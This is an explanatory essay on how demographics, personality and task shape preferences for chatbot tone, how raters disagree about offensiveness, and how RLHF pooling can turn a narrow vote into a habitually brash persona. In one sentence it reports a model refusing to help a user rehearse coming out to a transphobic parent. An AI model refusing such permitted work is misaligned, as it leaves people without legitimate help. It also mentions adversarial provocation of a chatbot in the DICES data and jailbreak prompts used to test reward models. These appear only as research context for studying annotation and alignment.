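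Some changes in rank would also happen by chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. This analysis did not include gender or education, so it cannot be used to check the gaps in PRISM.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a follow-up from June 2026, covers 51 models and 23,707 people and examines how people choose a winner. In about 42% of votes, the winner was ahead on almost everything. In another 41%, it was ahead on some aspects and tied on the rest, as when someone chose the better-written answer. In the remaining 17%, people chose a model despite preferring its rival on at least one aspect. People who judged in one of these ways were much more likely than chance would predict to do so again, even with different models and topics.

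Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. In a separate analysis, Prolific tested how well it could predict which answer someone would pick. Its best predictions, based on the content of the conversations, were right about 66% of the time, and adding information about the person choosing barely improved them.

### How a small tilt can move a ranking

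Age can move a model several places in a ranking, even though demographics are a poor guide to an individual's tastes. A made-up example shows how both can be true.

Suppose nine models each compete against the same opponent, and half the voters are young and half are old. Eight models win 54%, 53%, 52%, 51%, 49%, 48%, 47% and 46% of the votes at every age. The ninth is a breezy model that younger voters like slightly more than older voters do.

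| Voters | Breezy model's share of votes | Its rank among the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 5th |
| Younger half | 52.5% | 3rd |
| Older half | 47.5% | 7th |

The two age groups' scores for the breezy model differ by only five points, but they rank it four places apart because its closest competitors are separated by a point or two. With 2,000 voters in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

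If you had to guess how one person voted on the breezy model, knowing nothing about them, you would be right half the time. If you knew their age, your best guess would be that younger people voted for it and older people voted against it. You would then be right 52.5% of the time, or 25 more times in every thousand guesses.

The share of variation in votes that age explains is just as small, at a quarter of 1%. Each group's average is 0.025 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.025², or 0.000625. The total variance of a vote equally likely to go either way is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and 0.000625 ÷ 0.25 is 0.0025.

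The link between age and voting in this example has a Cramér's *V* of 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Prolific found a link of about the same strength between demographic groups and ways of judging.

Shifts in rank can therefore make a modest difference in taste look dramatic. If neighbouring models were ten points apart, the same difference would not change the breezy model's rank. A developer trying to please younger people on average might gain a few points by making its model breezier. But if it chose the tone for each user by age alone, it would choose wrongly for nearly half of them.

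### Empathy, occupation and the task at hand

Personality may be a better guide to taste than demographics. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) studied more than 1,300 comparisons of advice about personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short yourself. Nine models wrote the advice, and the roughly 200 people who compared it had also filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy.

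People with above-average empathy ranked Meta's Llama 3 70B first or second, though it came fifth among all participants. People with lower empathy ranked Alibaba's Qwen1.5 110B first or second. In the researchers' example, nearly half of Llama's answer acknowledged the person's feelings, with lines such as "You have every right to feel". Qwen's answer moved quickly to what the person could do or say.

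The Llama model used the fewest emotional words, yet participants described it as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for the Qwen model. Acknowledging someone's feelings may matter more than using emotional words. The overall favourite, Claude 3 Opus, combined sympathy with assertive wording, so a chatbot evidently doesn't have to sound timid for people to find it kind. About 70% of the verbs it used after "I" suggested authority, compared with 12.5% for the Qwen model.

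Empathy might also explain part of the difference between men and women. Women scored somewhat higher on the questionnaire, and they tended to rank the Llama model higher and the Qwen model lower than men did. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether men and women with equal empathy still ranked the models differently.

Their comparison of countries is less reliable because only 26 participants were American. If those 26 made an average share of the comparisons, each model's American rank is based on about 20 votes. British and American rankings of the Qwen model differed by up to seven places. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this gap to greater empathy among the British, but the Americans scored higher on empathy in the study.

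A person's job may matter too. For an earlier survey, *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave 327 employees of a large technology company a chatbot with sliders from 1 to 5 for formality, human-likeness, empathy, sociability and humour. Employees chose their preferred settings for seven uses, including coding, customer service and support with wellbeing.

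Gender and age made no significant difference. Technical staff, such as software engineers, chose lower settings than business staff for everything except formality. They set human-likeness at 2.44 on average, against 2.83 for business staff, and humour at 1.97 against 2.24. When the researchers accounted for gender, age and the chatbot's use at the same time, only the gap in human-likeness remained significant. All the participants worked for one company, so other occupations may differ in other ways. Still, a developer's own engineers may be more likely than its customers to find a persona too friendly.

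The tone people preferred depended more on what they were using the chatbot for than on who they were. They set empathy at 3.41 for wellbeing and 2.14 for coding, a gap several times larger than the one between technical and business staff. Humour ranged from 1.77 for customer service to 2.67 for writing stories. This humour consisted of puns and wordplay, so the settings do not measure how much mockery people would tolerate. But they do suggest that the same person may want different tones for different tasks.

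### Differences between countries

Evidence on countries is patchier. In PRISM, no region stood out for wanting politeness, but people from the Nordic countries were about 19 points more likely than others to ask for a model that adapts to its user. Among those who took a clear position on human-likeness, people from Germany and its neighbours were about 43 points less likely to want a human-like model. That estimate is very imprecise because few people took a clear position, and only a small share of them came from these countries.

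Prolific found a more consistent difference between Americans and Britons. Models whose main strength was the substance of their answers, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked three to four places higher in the US, while models that did better on style, including Anthropic's Claude Opus models, ranked three to four places higher in the UK. A gap of a few points could be enough to move a model that far, as the example of the breezy model shows. "Style" here includes how readable and personable an answer is, so the finding does not show that Britons care more about politeness.

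These results come mostly from a narrow part of the world. HUMAINE covers only two countries, and PRISM includes few people from Africa, Asia or South America. PRISM's participants also all spoke English, which matters for research on politeness. French speakers have to decide whether a chatbot should call them *tu* or *vous*, but a survey in English can't measure that preference directly because English uses "you" for both.

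*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* releases Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in several languages, made by people in five countries. It uses a new method of selecting answers to capture a wider range of preferences. Other researchers could use the dataset to test whether national differences in tone preferences persist when people have more varied answers to choose from.

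### Wanting less politeness is not wanting abuse

Only four of PRISM's 1,500 respondents asked for the opposite of politeness, and another four had mixed feelings. The first four may have wanted bluntness, slang or swearing rather than insults. The other people who did not request politeness simply didn't mention it, so the gap between men and women does not measure a difference in how much they want abuse. A man who doesn't need a chatbot to call his bookshop "a lovely plan" may still object if it mocks the plan.

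None of these studies measured how the wish for an insulting chatbot varies by age, gender, education or country. Four people are too few to divide into groups, and the experiments compared models that were mostly meant to be helpful. In Wang and colleagues' qualitative comparison of four leading models, for example, every model offered emotional support and encouragement along with its advice, so the people who preferred the more practical answers were not choosing contemptuous ones.

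A few comments in PRISM hint that some people might want hostility to be available for a purpose, but not by default. One respondent wrote that a model should not be aggressive or abusive "unless expressly requested". Another was frustrated that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, where a hostile character would have been useful.

A direct test would show people two answers with the same content, one blunt but respectful and the other contemptuous, and ask which they preferred. It would also need to vary whether the contempt was aimed at the user or at somebody else. Even then, group averages could be misleading. If the people who enjoy insults are spread evenly across ages, genders and countries, comparing those groups would show no difference, however many such people there were.

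## Do groups disagree about what is offensive?

Groups disagree about what is offensive, most visibly when a remark touches on one group's history. But individuals within each group disagree far more than the groups do, and some group differences found in one study disappeared or reversed in another.

Two people may both dislike insults and want a courteous chatbot, yet disagree about whether a particular remark is an insult. One might read "Did you plan this on a napkin?" as friendly teasing, and the other as contempt. They would give the same answers in a survey of preferences but label the remark differently.

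Developers use such labels to train chat models and the safety classifiers that flag unacceptable text. Safety training won't penalise a persona for making the napkin joke if the labels mark it as acceptable, but will teach the persona to stay milder if they mark it as offensive. The raters' threshold therefore limits how abrasive a persona can become, even if its audience would enjoy something harsher.

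### A dataset built around disagreement

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings of each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected at least 60 for each of the 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety).

In DICES-350, the same 123 American raters judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were less balanced than planned, with 49 members of Generation Z but only two White millennials. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the US. Between 60 and 70 raters judged each conversation.

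In DICES-350, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the rater's verdict "unsafe". A polite conversation could therefore count as "unsafe" only because the chatbot had endorsed a brand, so DICES measures something broader than offence. About 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Google's in-house experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority considered them safe, and the reverse happened with only 4%. A developer that relies on experts instead of the public can therefore greatly change which conversations count as unsafe, whatever the demographics of either group.

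The conversations are unusual because people were trying to provoke the chatbot, an early one from Google's LaMDA project, into saying something unacceptable. Its blunders may not resemble the deliberate sarcasm of a modern persona.

### Race, gender, age and country

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests that they "look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters (about 16 of 23) and 36% of White raters (about 9 of 25) called this unsafe. The chatbot's breezy tone was enough to offend people who associate lynching with violence against their own families and communities, even though it insulted nobody. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

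After Homan and colleagues accounted for other characteristics, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference across all 1,340 conversations, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to object, while East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of objecting rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. However, only ten raters were Indigenous.

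The evidence is unclear on whether older or younger people are stricter. Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor, but they report in their results that older people gave fewer "safe" ratings and in their discussion that younger people were more likely to answer "unsafe". In the lynching example, the older raters were stricter (67% against 55% for Generation Z).

DICES also doesn't settle whether judgments differ by country. Aroyo and colleagues collected the larger part of the dataset to compare India with the US, but their paper concentrates on the American part. Homan and colleagues did not include country as a predictor.

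### Comparing agreement within and across groups

A group may object more often than others even when its members disagree strongly with each other. To find out whether a group's members share an outlook, *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares their agreement with each other to their agreement with outsiders.

The method starts with every pair of raters inside the group. It counts how often the two people give different labels and compares this with how often they would differ by chance:

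agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers then repeat the calculation with pairs made up of one member and one outsider, and divide the two results:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders

An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse. The index does not measure whether a group is strict or lenient.

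Suppose pairs would disagree 50% of the time by chance, two members of a group disagree 40% of the time, and a member and an outsider disagree 42% of the time. The score for two members is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.20, and the score for a member and an outsider is 1 − 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.16. The index is 0.20 ÷ 0.16, or 1.25. A difference of only two percentage points in how often people disagree can therefore produce an index that looks like a substantial effect.

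To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keep the ratings unchanged, and recalculate the scores many times. If the randomly assembled groups rarely score as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This procedure also accounts for each person having rated many conversations, which simpler tests ignore.

In DICES-350, no age group or gender stood out, and Latine raters were the only racial or ethnic group with a significant index. Several combinations of race and gender were also significant:

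| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men stood out for being lenient, choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Only their index remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues did not test combinations of age and race because some of those groups were too small.

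They also applied the method to D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. Here geography mattered, with an index of 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. Age mattered too, especially within regions. People over 50 in China and culturally related countries had a high index of 2.23, mainly because they hardly agreed with outsiders (0.061). Their agreement with each other was also low (0.137).

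### Do the patterns replicate?

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the same index to 637 raters' judgments of 1,000 AI-generated images. They recruited more than 20 people for every combination of age, gender and ethnicity, so they could examine age and ethnicity together. Looking at age alone would have hidden the groups with the most distinctive views. The index was only 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole, but 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black millennials.

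Most of the race and gender patterns in DICES did not reappear. White men's index fell from 1.26 to 1.02, while White women's rose from 0.75 to 1.14. Asian women scored 0.54 in DICES, but here East Asian women scored 1.05 and South Asian women 1.15. Only Black women had nearly the same index in both studies. The replication is imperfect because it used images instead of conversations, but the DICES results for White men and Asian women came from only nine people each. The DICES analysis also used a single Asian category, which may have combined East and South Asian women whose ratings leaned in opposite directions.

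The differences between groups in the image study were statistically clear but small. A randomly chosen Black rater would find an image more harmful than a randomly chosen White rater would with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X.

Raters also judged how harmful *other people* would find each image. On that question, the figures shrank to 0.53 for race and 0.52 for gender. People seem to realise that others have different thresholds, so a developer could narrow the gap between groups by changing the question.

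### Individuals differ more than groups

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the sceptical case most directly in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They measured how much of the disagreement about each item in three datasets came from demographics. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of it, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

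Small group effects can still be real. Averaging the answers of *n* people shrinks the variance due to their personal quirks to 1/*n* of its original size, but leaves any consistent difference between groups unchanged. A difference that is invisible when comparing two people can therefore be obvious when comparing two hundred. For the same reason, age could shift a model's ranking without predicting much about any one person's taste in tone.

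Much of the remaining variation seems to come from people's own sensitivity and the difficulty of the item. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when two AI models would give the same label as a human annotator. Race and gender explained almost nothing (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where higher values mean a better fit). Adding item difficulty, the annotator's sensitivity and agreement within the annotator's group raised this to 0.213. The comparison somewhat favors sensitivity over demographics, because the researchers calculated sensitivity from the same labels they used to judge agreement.

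A fairer test would use attitudes and experiences that researchers measure separately. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 17,000 raters in which people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call a post toxic. They also cite a study that found raters' identities and beliefs were linked more strongly to their judgments of anti-Black posts than to their judgments of vulgar ones. People may therefore split differently over profanity than over contempt for a group.

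Differences in how carefully groups rate can also look like differences in opinion. Careful raters agree with each other more than they agree with careless ones, so a group with more careful members would have an index above 1 even if its views were the same as everyone else's. In DICES-350, the quality check removed none of the 22 Latine raters but 19 of the other 101. If the check missed some careless raters, the Latine raters' high index might partly reflect more careful rating.

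### How a label can hide a group

Even a modest group effect can matter if it changes the label that a developer uses. For example, 100 people, 20 of whom have a regional accent, might rate a chat model's joke about that accent. If 12 of those 20 (60%) and 18 of the other 80 (22.5%) find the joke offensive, the overall rate is 30%.

| Rule | What it looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30 of 100 object | Acceptable |
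| Average score | 0.30 | A mild penalty, or a verdict that depends on the cut-off |
| Group-sensitive: flag the joke if most of any group objects | 12 of 20 object | Offensive |

If a joke about an accent offends only a minority of raters, a majority vote gives it the same label as a joke that nobody minded. Safety training based on that label then won't discourage the joke, and the model may repeat it to people with that accent.

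An average doesn't show who objected, so a joke that mildly divides everyone gets the same 0.30. The accent joke's score also depends on who is recruited. If people with the accent made up 5% of raters instead of 20%, the score would fall to about 0.24, and if they made up half, it would rise to about 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.25, the choice of raters could determine whether the joke passes.

Small panels make recruitment even more important. If five people are chosen at random from a large pool with the same proportions, there is only a 16% chance that most of them will object. If all five have the accent, the chance is 68%. Similarly, the full DICES panel judged the lynching conversation unsafe by 61 votes to 35, but fewer than half of the White raters did.

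The group-sensitive rule protects people with the accent, but it overrides the 70 raters who didn't object, including eight who have the accent. It can also flag a group difference that is due to chance. If a developer recruits twelve groups of ten people, as planned for DICES, and 30% of the population behind each group dislikes a joke, at least one group will have a majority against it about 44% of the time. Larger groups would make this much rarer.

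Rastogi and colleagues used real ratings to simulate panels of five raters. They averaged each panel's scores and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 images that involved bias, they found 24 to 28 such images for each of three groups: South Asian, Latine and Black raters. The choice of panel changed the verdict on about 6% of the 450 images, a small share but concentrated in material about identity.

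Majority votes and averages apply to judgements of a single answer. Pairwise comparisons raise related problems when a developer pools them.

### Whose threshold do automated judges reproduce?

Developers can also ask a model to rate answers. The model applies its threshold for offensiveness to every answer it judges, so if that threshold resembles one group's views, those views could influence many ratings.

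Alipour and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human annotators in five datasets of offensive language or hate speech. The only consistent gap was that both models matched White annotators better than Black ones. In NLPositionality, a dataset of social media posts rated by online volunteers, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators. Some of this gap could be noise, because most of the datasets had few Black annotators and averages from small groups are unreliable. But the models also matched White annotators better when the researchers compared them with individual annotators instead of group averages, which avoids this problem.

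Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They tested the same two models and Llama 3.3 70B on four tasks, and the estimated chance of agreeing with any demographic group stayed between 46% and 55%. The favoured group also changed from one dataset to another. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them much better than demographics did.

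The two studies conflict less than they seem to. NLPositionality found that models agreed slightly more with non-White annotators than with White ones. But its non-White category includes Asian annotators, and in the study by Alipour and colleagues, GPT-4o mini matched Asian annotators almost as well as White ones (0.65 against 0.66). Grouping Asian and Black annotators together could easily hide the gap that Alipour and colleagues found.

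A developer might try to correct a judge by telling it to answer as a member of a particular group. When Rastogi and colleagues did this with a small Gemma model, its correlation with the group's ratings rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared eight invented personas with eight human annotators who had labelled abusive conversations with chatbots. Seven of the annotators were closest to the same persona, a white British woman called Olivia, and six personas were not the closest match for anyone. The annotators may have resembled Olivia, but the other personas did not reproduce the range of views their descriptions suggested.

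Models also tend to overestimate how much people agree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked models what share of people would find each text offensive. The models' estimates were below 10% for 37% of the texts, but the actual share was that low for only 17%. Giving the models a particular rater's background reduced the 37% to about 27%, apparently by making them account for differences between readers.

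Training a model to follow instructions may make this worse. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of human answers in 20 datasets. Instruction tuning improved predictions when people mostly agreed but worsened them when opinions were divided. An automated judge may therefore be least reliable on remarks that some people enjoy and others find insulting, which are the ones that make a persona's limits hardest to set.

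## How can a divided audience produce a brash reward signal?

A brash answer can beat a polite one in pooled comparisons even when most raters lean towards politeness. This happens when the people who like the brash answer choose it much more consistently than everyone else chooses the polite one. Training can then make the model habitually brash, even though the lead was narrow. Brashness can also win because the wrong people are rating, because the model's brash answers happen to be its funniest, or because users who dislike the tone have left. The examples below use invented percentages to show how each could happen.

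### One score for everyone

Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that can also rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often raters will choose answer A over answer B from the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The reward model receives the user's message and the answer but no information about the rater, so an answer gets the same score whoever judged it.

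The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and depart from it only by chance. If an answer wins 55% of its comparisons, the formula treats it as slightly better for everybody, even though the 55% could come from people who disagree sharply.

Take the polite and contemptuous answers about the bookshop lease. Suppose 70% of raters choose the polite answer 60% of the time, and the other 30% enjoy mockery and choose the brash answer 90% of the time. The brash answer's share of the votes is:

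0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55

The brash answer wins 55% of comparisons even though most raters lean toward polite answers. Those polite-leaning raters still choose the brash answer 40% of the time, and they supply slightly more than half of its votes.

The brash answer's lead is fragile. It would disappear if the majority chose the polite answer more than about 67% of the time, if the minority made up less than 20% of raters, or if the minority chose the brash answer less than about 73% of the time.

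Real votes do not fit a single scale perfectly either. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the formula predicts. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

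This is likely because people compare similar things on the few details that differ. Two answers that give the same advice in different tones are also nearly identical, so people might choose between them by tone more often than their general scores suggest. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for reward models, because their data cover whole models, not individual answers.

### How training enlarges a small lead

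A 55% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. The developer then trains the chat model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is based on *KL divergence*, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and the developer sets its weight, β. The best possible trade-off has a simple form:

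new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the brash answer by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the odds are now 7.4 to 1, so it gives the brash one 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for β. The table shows how the same 55% win rate would affect models with different starting points.

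| Chance of the brash answer before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.6% | over 99.9% |

A model that started at even odds would keep the audience's 55–45 split only if β were 1. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one answer, and training with β at 0.1 makes the model give that answer 99.9999% of the time.

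The starting point matters because an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models. A chat model that learned courtesy from its example dialogues might write a contemptuous answer so rarely that a modest reward makes little difference.

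Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers usually combine several rewards. If the pooled votes had a weight of 0.1 and the two answers tied on everything else, the odds favoring the brash answer at β = 0.1 would be only 1.2 to 1. Even with the votes at full weight, the other answer would become more likely if the brash answer's weighted safety score were more than 0.20 lower.

The amplification works in both directions, so a moderate change in one group's votes can reverse the default persona. If the majority chose the polite answer 75% of the time instead of 60%, the brash answer would win 44.5% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, a model that started at even odds would then give the brash answer about 10% of the time instead of 88%.

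### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's taste in jokes or the instructions the rater was following. They proved that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

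The Borda count picks the answer with more votes when there are only two, but with three, an answer can lose to another head-to-head and still receive a higher reward. Suppose the majority now chooses the polite answer over the brash one 70% of the time, which is enough for the polite answer to win. Suppose also that the developer includes a vague answer that gives no real advice.

| Comparison | Majority (70% of raters) | Minority (30%) | Everyone |
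|---|---|---|---|
| Polite beats brash | 70% | 10% | 52% |
| Polite beats vague | 95% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Brash beats vague | 89% | 90% | 89% |

On average, the polite answer wins 67% of its comparisons and the brash one wins 69%, so the brash answer's reward is about 0.06 higher. At β = 0.1, that difference makes the brash answer 1.8 times as likely as the polite one if the two started out equally likely. The polite answer gets the lower reward because the minority finds it as dull as the vague one. A developer could change which tone gets the higher reward by adding or removing weak alternatives, even if nobody's taste changed.

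Each group in this table follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but the combined audience does not. Under the formula, the first and third rows together imply that the polite answer beats the vague one 90% of the time, but the actual rate is 81.5%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a formula can fit every individual without fitting the population.

The Borda result assumes that raters see every pair of answers equally often, so it may not hold when comparisons are collected differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

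Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in real preference data. Half of the comparisons in their dataset came from raters looking for the more helpful answer, and half from raters looking for the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts. One trained on both sets, without labels to tell them apart, did so for 25%. Raters with different tastes in tone could divide a dataset similarly, though this experiment did not test tone.

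Borda counts also give raters a reason to exaggerate. In the original two-answer example, the minority could raise the brash answer's share from 55% to 58% by choosing it every time. The brash answer would get only 30% if everyone always voted for their usual favourite, so it wins partly because the majority often votes for it.

### Winning votes and pleasing people

A brash answer that wins on votes may or may not leave the audience better off. One way to estimate this is to assume that people choose more consistently when they care more. On that assumption, the minority, who choose the brash answer 90% of the time, prefer it by 2.2, and the majority, who choose the polite answer 60% of the time, prefer it by 0.4. The average preference is 0.3 × 2.2 − 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.38 in favour of the brash answer.

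But the assumption could easily be wrong. Someone rating an answer about a stranger's bookshop may not care much about its tone, but may be hurt when a chatbot mocks their own plans. If the insult is really 2 points worse for each person in the majority, the average becomes 0.3 × 2.2 − 0.7 × 2, or −0.74, even though the votes are the same. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a general limit of pairwise data, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

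Pooling matches the average when hidden context affects every answer in the same way. Tone probably violates this condition, since people are likely to disagree more about mockery than about a plain answer. Pooling also tends to give too little weight to extreme tastes, which can hurt both people who love the brash answer and people who hate it. If consistency reflects strength of feeling and the majority chose politeness 70% of the time, the brash answer would lose the vote but still be better on average.

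*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the result can get using *distortion*, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit people actually get. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and k (β in the paper, but unrelated to the penalty weight above) describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. At k = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

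If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

when there are many possible answers. At k = 5, this is about 2.5. RLHF without a KL penalty picks the Borda winner, for which Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit equal to the square of that expression, or 6.4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduced the limit to twice the expression, or 5.1. In the worst case, then, the best answer could be worth up to five times as much to the average user as the one that training selects.

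Restricting how far the model can move from its starting point makes the worst case much worse. With that restriction, a very small group could make a model brash, as a simplified version of the example in Gölz and colleagues' proof shows.

| Answer | Worth to 97% of users | Worth to the other 3% | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brash | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

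Suppose almost every comparison sets the excellent answer against one of the other two. At k = 5, the brash answer wins 3.6% of its comparisons and the plain one wins 3.2%, so the brash answer gets a higher reward. If the brash and plain answers were compared directly, 71% of votes would go to the plain one, but the dataset contains almost no such comparisons. If the chat model almost never writes the excellent answer and must stay close to its starting point, training will favour the brash answer over the plain one.

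This requires an unusually lopsided dataset, and typical losses are probably much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. A pooling method with the lowest possible worst-case distortion had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, so that group's best option would have been 28% better. Coffee preferences may be easier to pool than preferences about insults, but the result suggests that ordinary disagreement causes losses far below the theoretical extremes.

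Chatbot users lose something when everyone gets the same default. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated preferences from about 128,000 Arena comparisons and simulated choosing among answers from ten models. Answers chosen by the user's message alone had a predicted win rate of 54% against the single best model, which rose to 65% when the choice also took the user's tastes into account. They measured tastes for qualities such as accuracy, length and formatting, but not for contempt.

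### Too many fans among the raters

In the two-answer example, the brash answer wins only if fans make up more than 20% of the raters. Suppose 15% of a chat model's users enjoy mockery. With a representative group of raters, the brash answer would get 47.5% of the votes, and training would make it rarer. If the developer happened to recruit raters from a group where fans were twice as common, its share would rise to 55%.

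A small group of raters can be unrepresentative by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. If a developer drew 40 people at random from users of whom 15% enjoy mockery, and each made the same number of comparisons, there would be a 14% chance that at least nine of them enjoyed it, which would be enough for the brash answer to win.

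Balancing the raters' demographics would not necessarily prevent this. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) acknowledges that its labellers were more likely to be White and American, an imbalance outsiders could check against the population. A surplus of people who enjoy mockery would be harder to spot, because age, gender and education are poor predictors of a person's taste in tone. Outsiders also often can't check how developers chose raters or combined their votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

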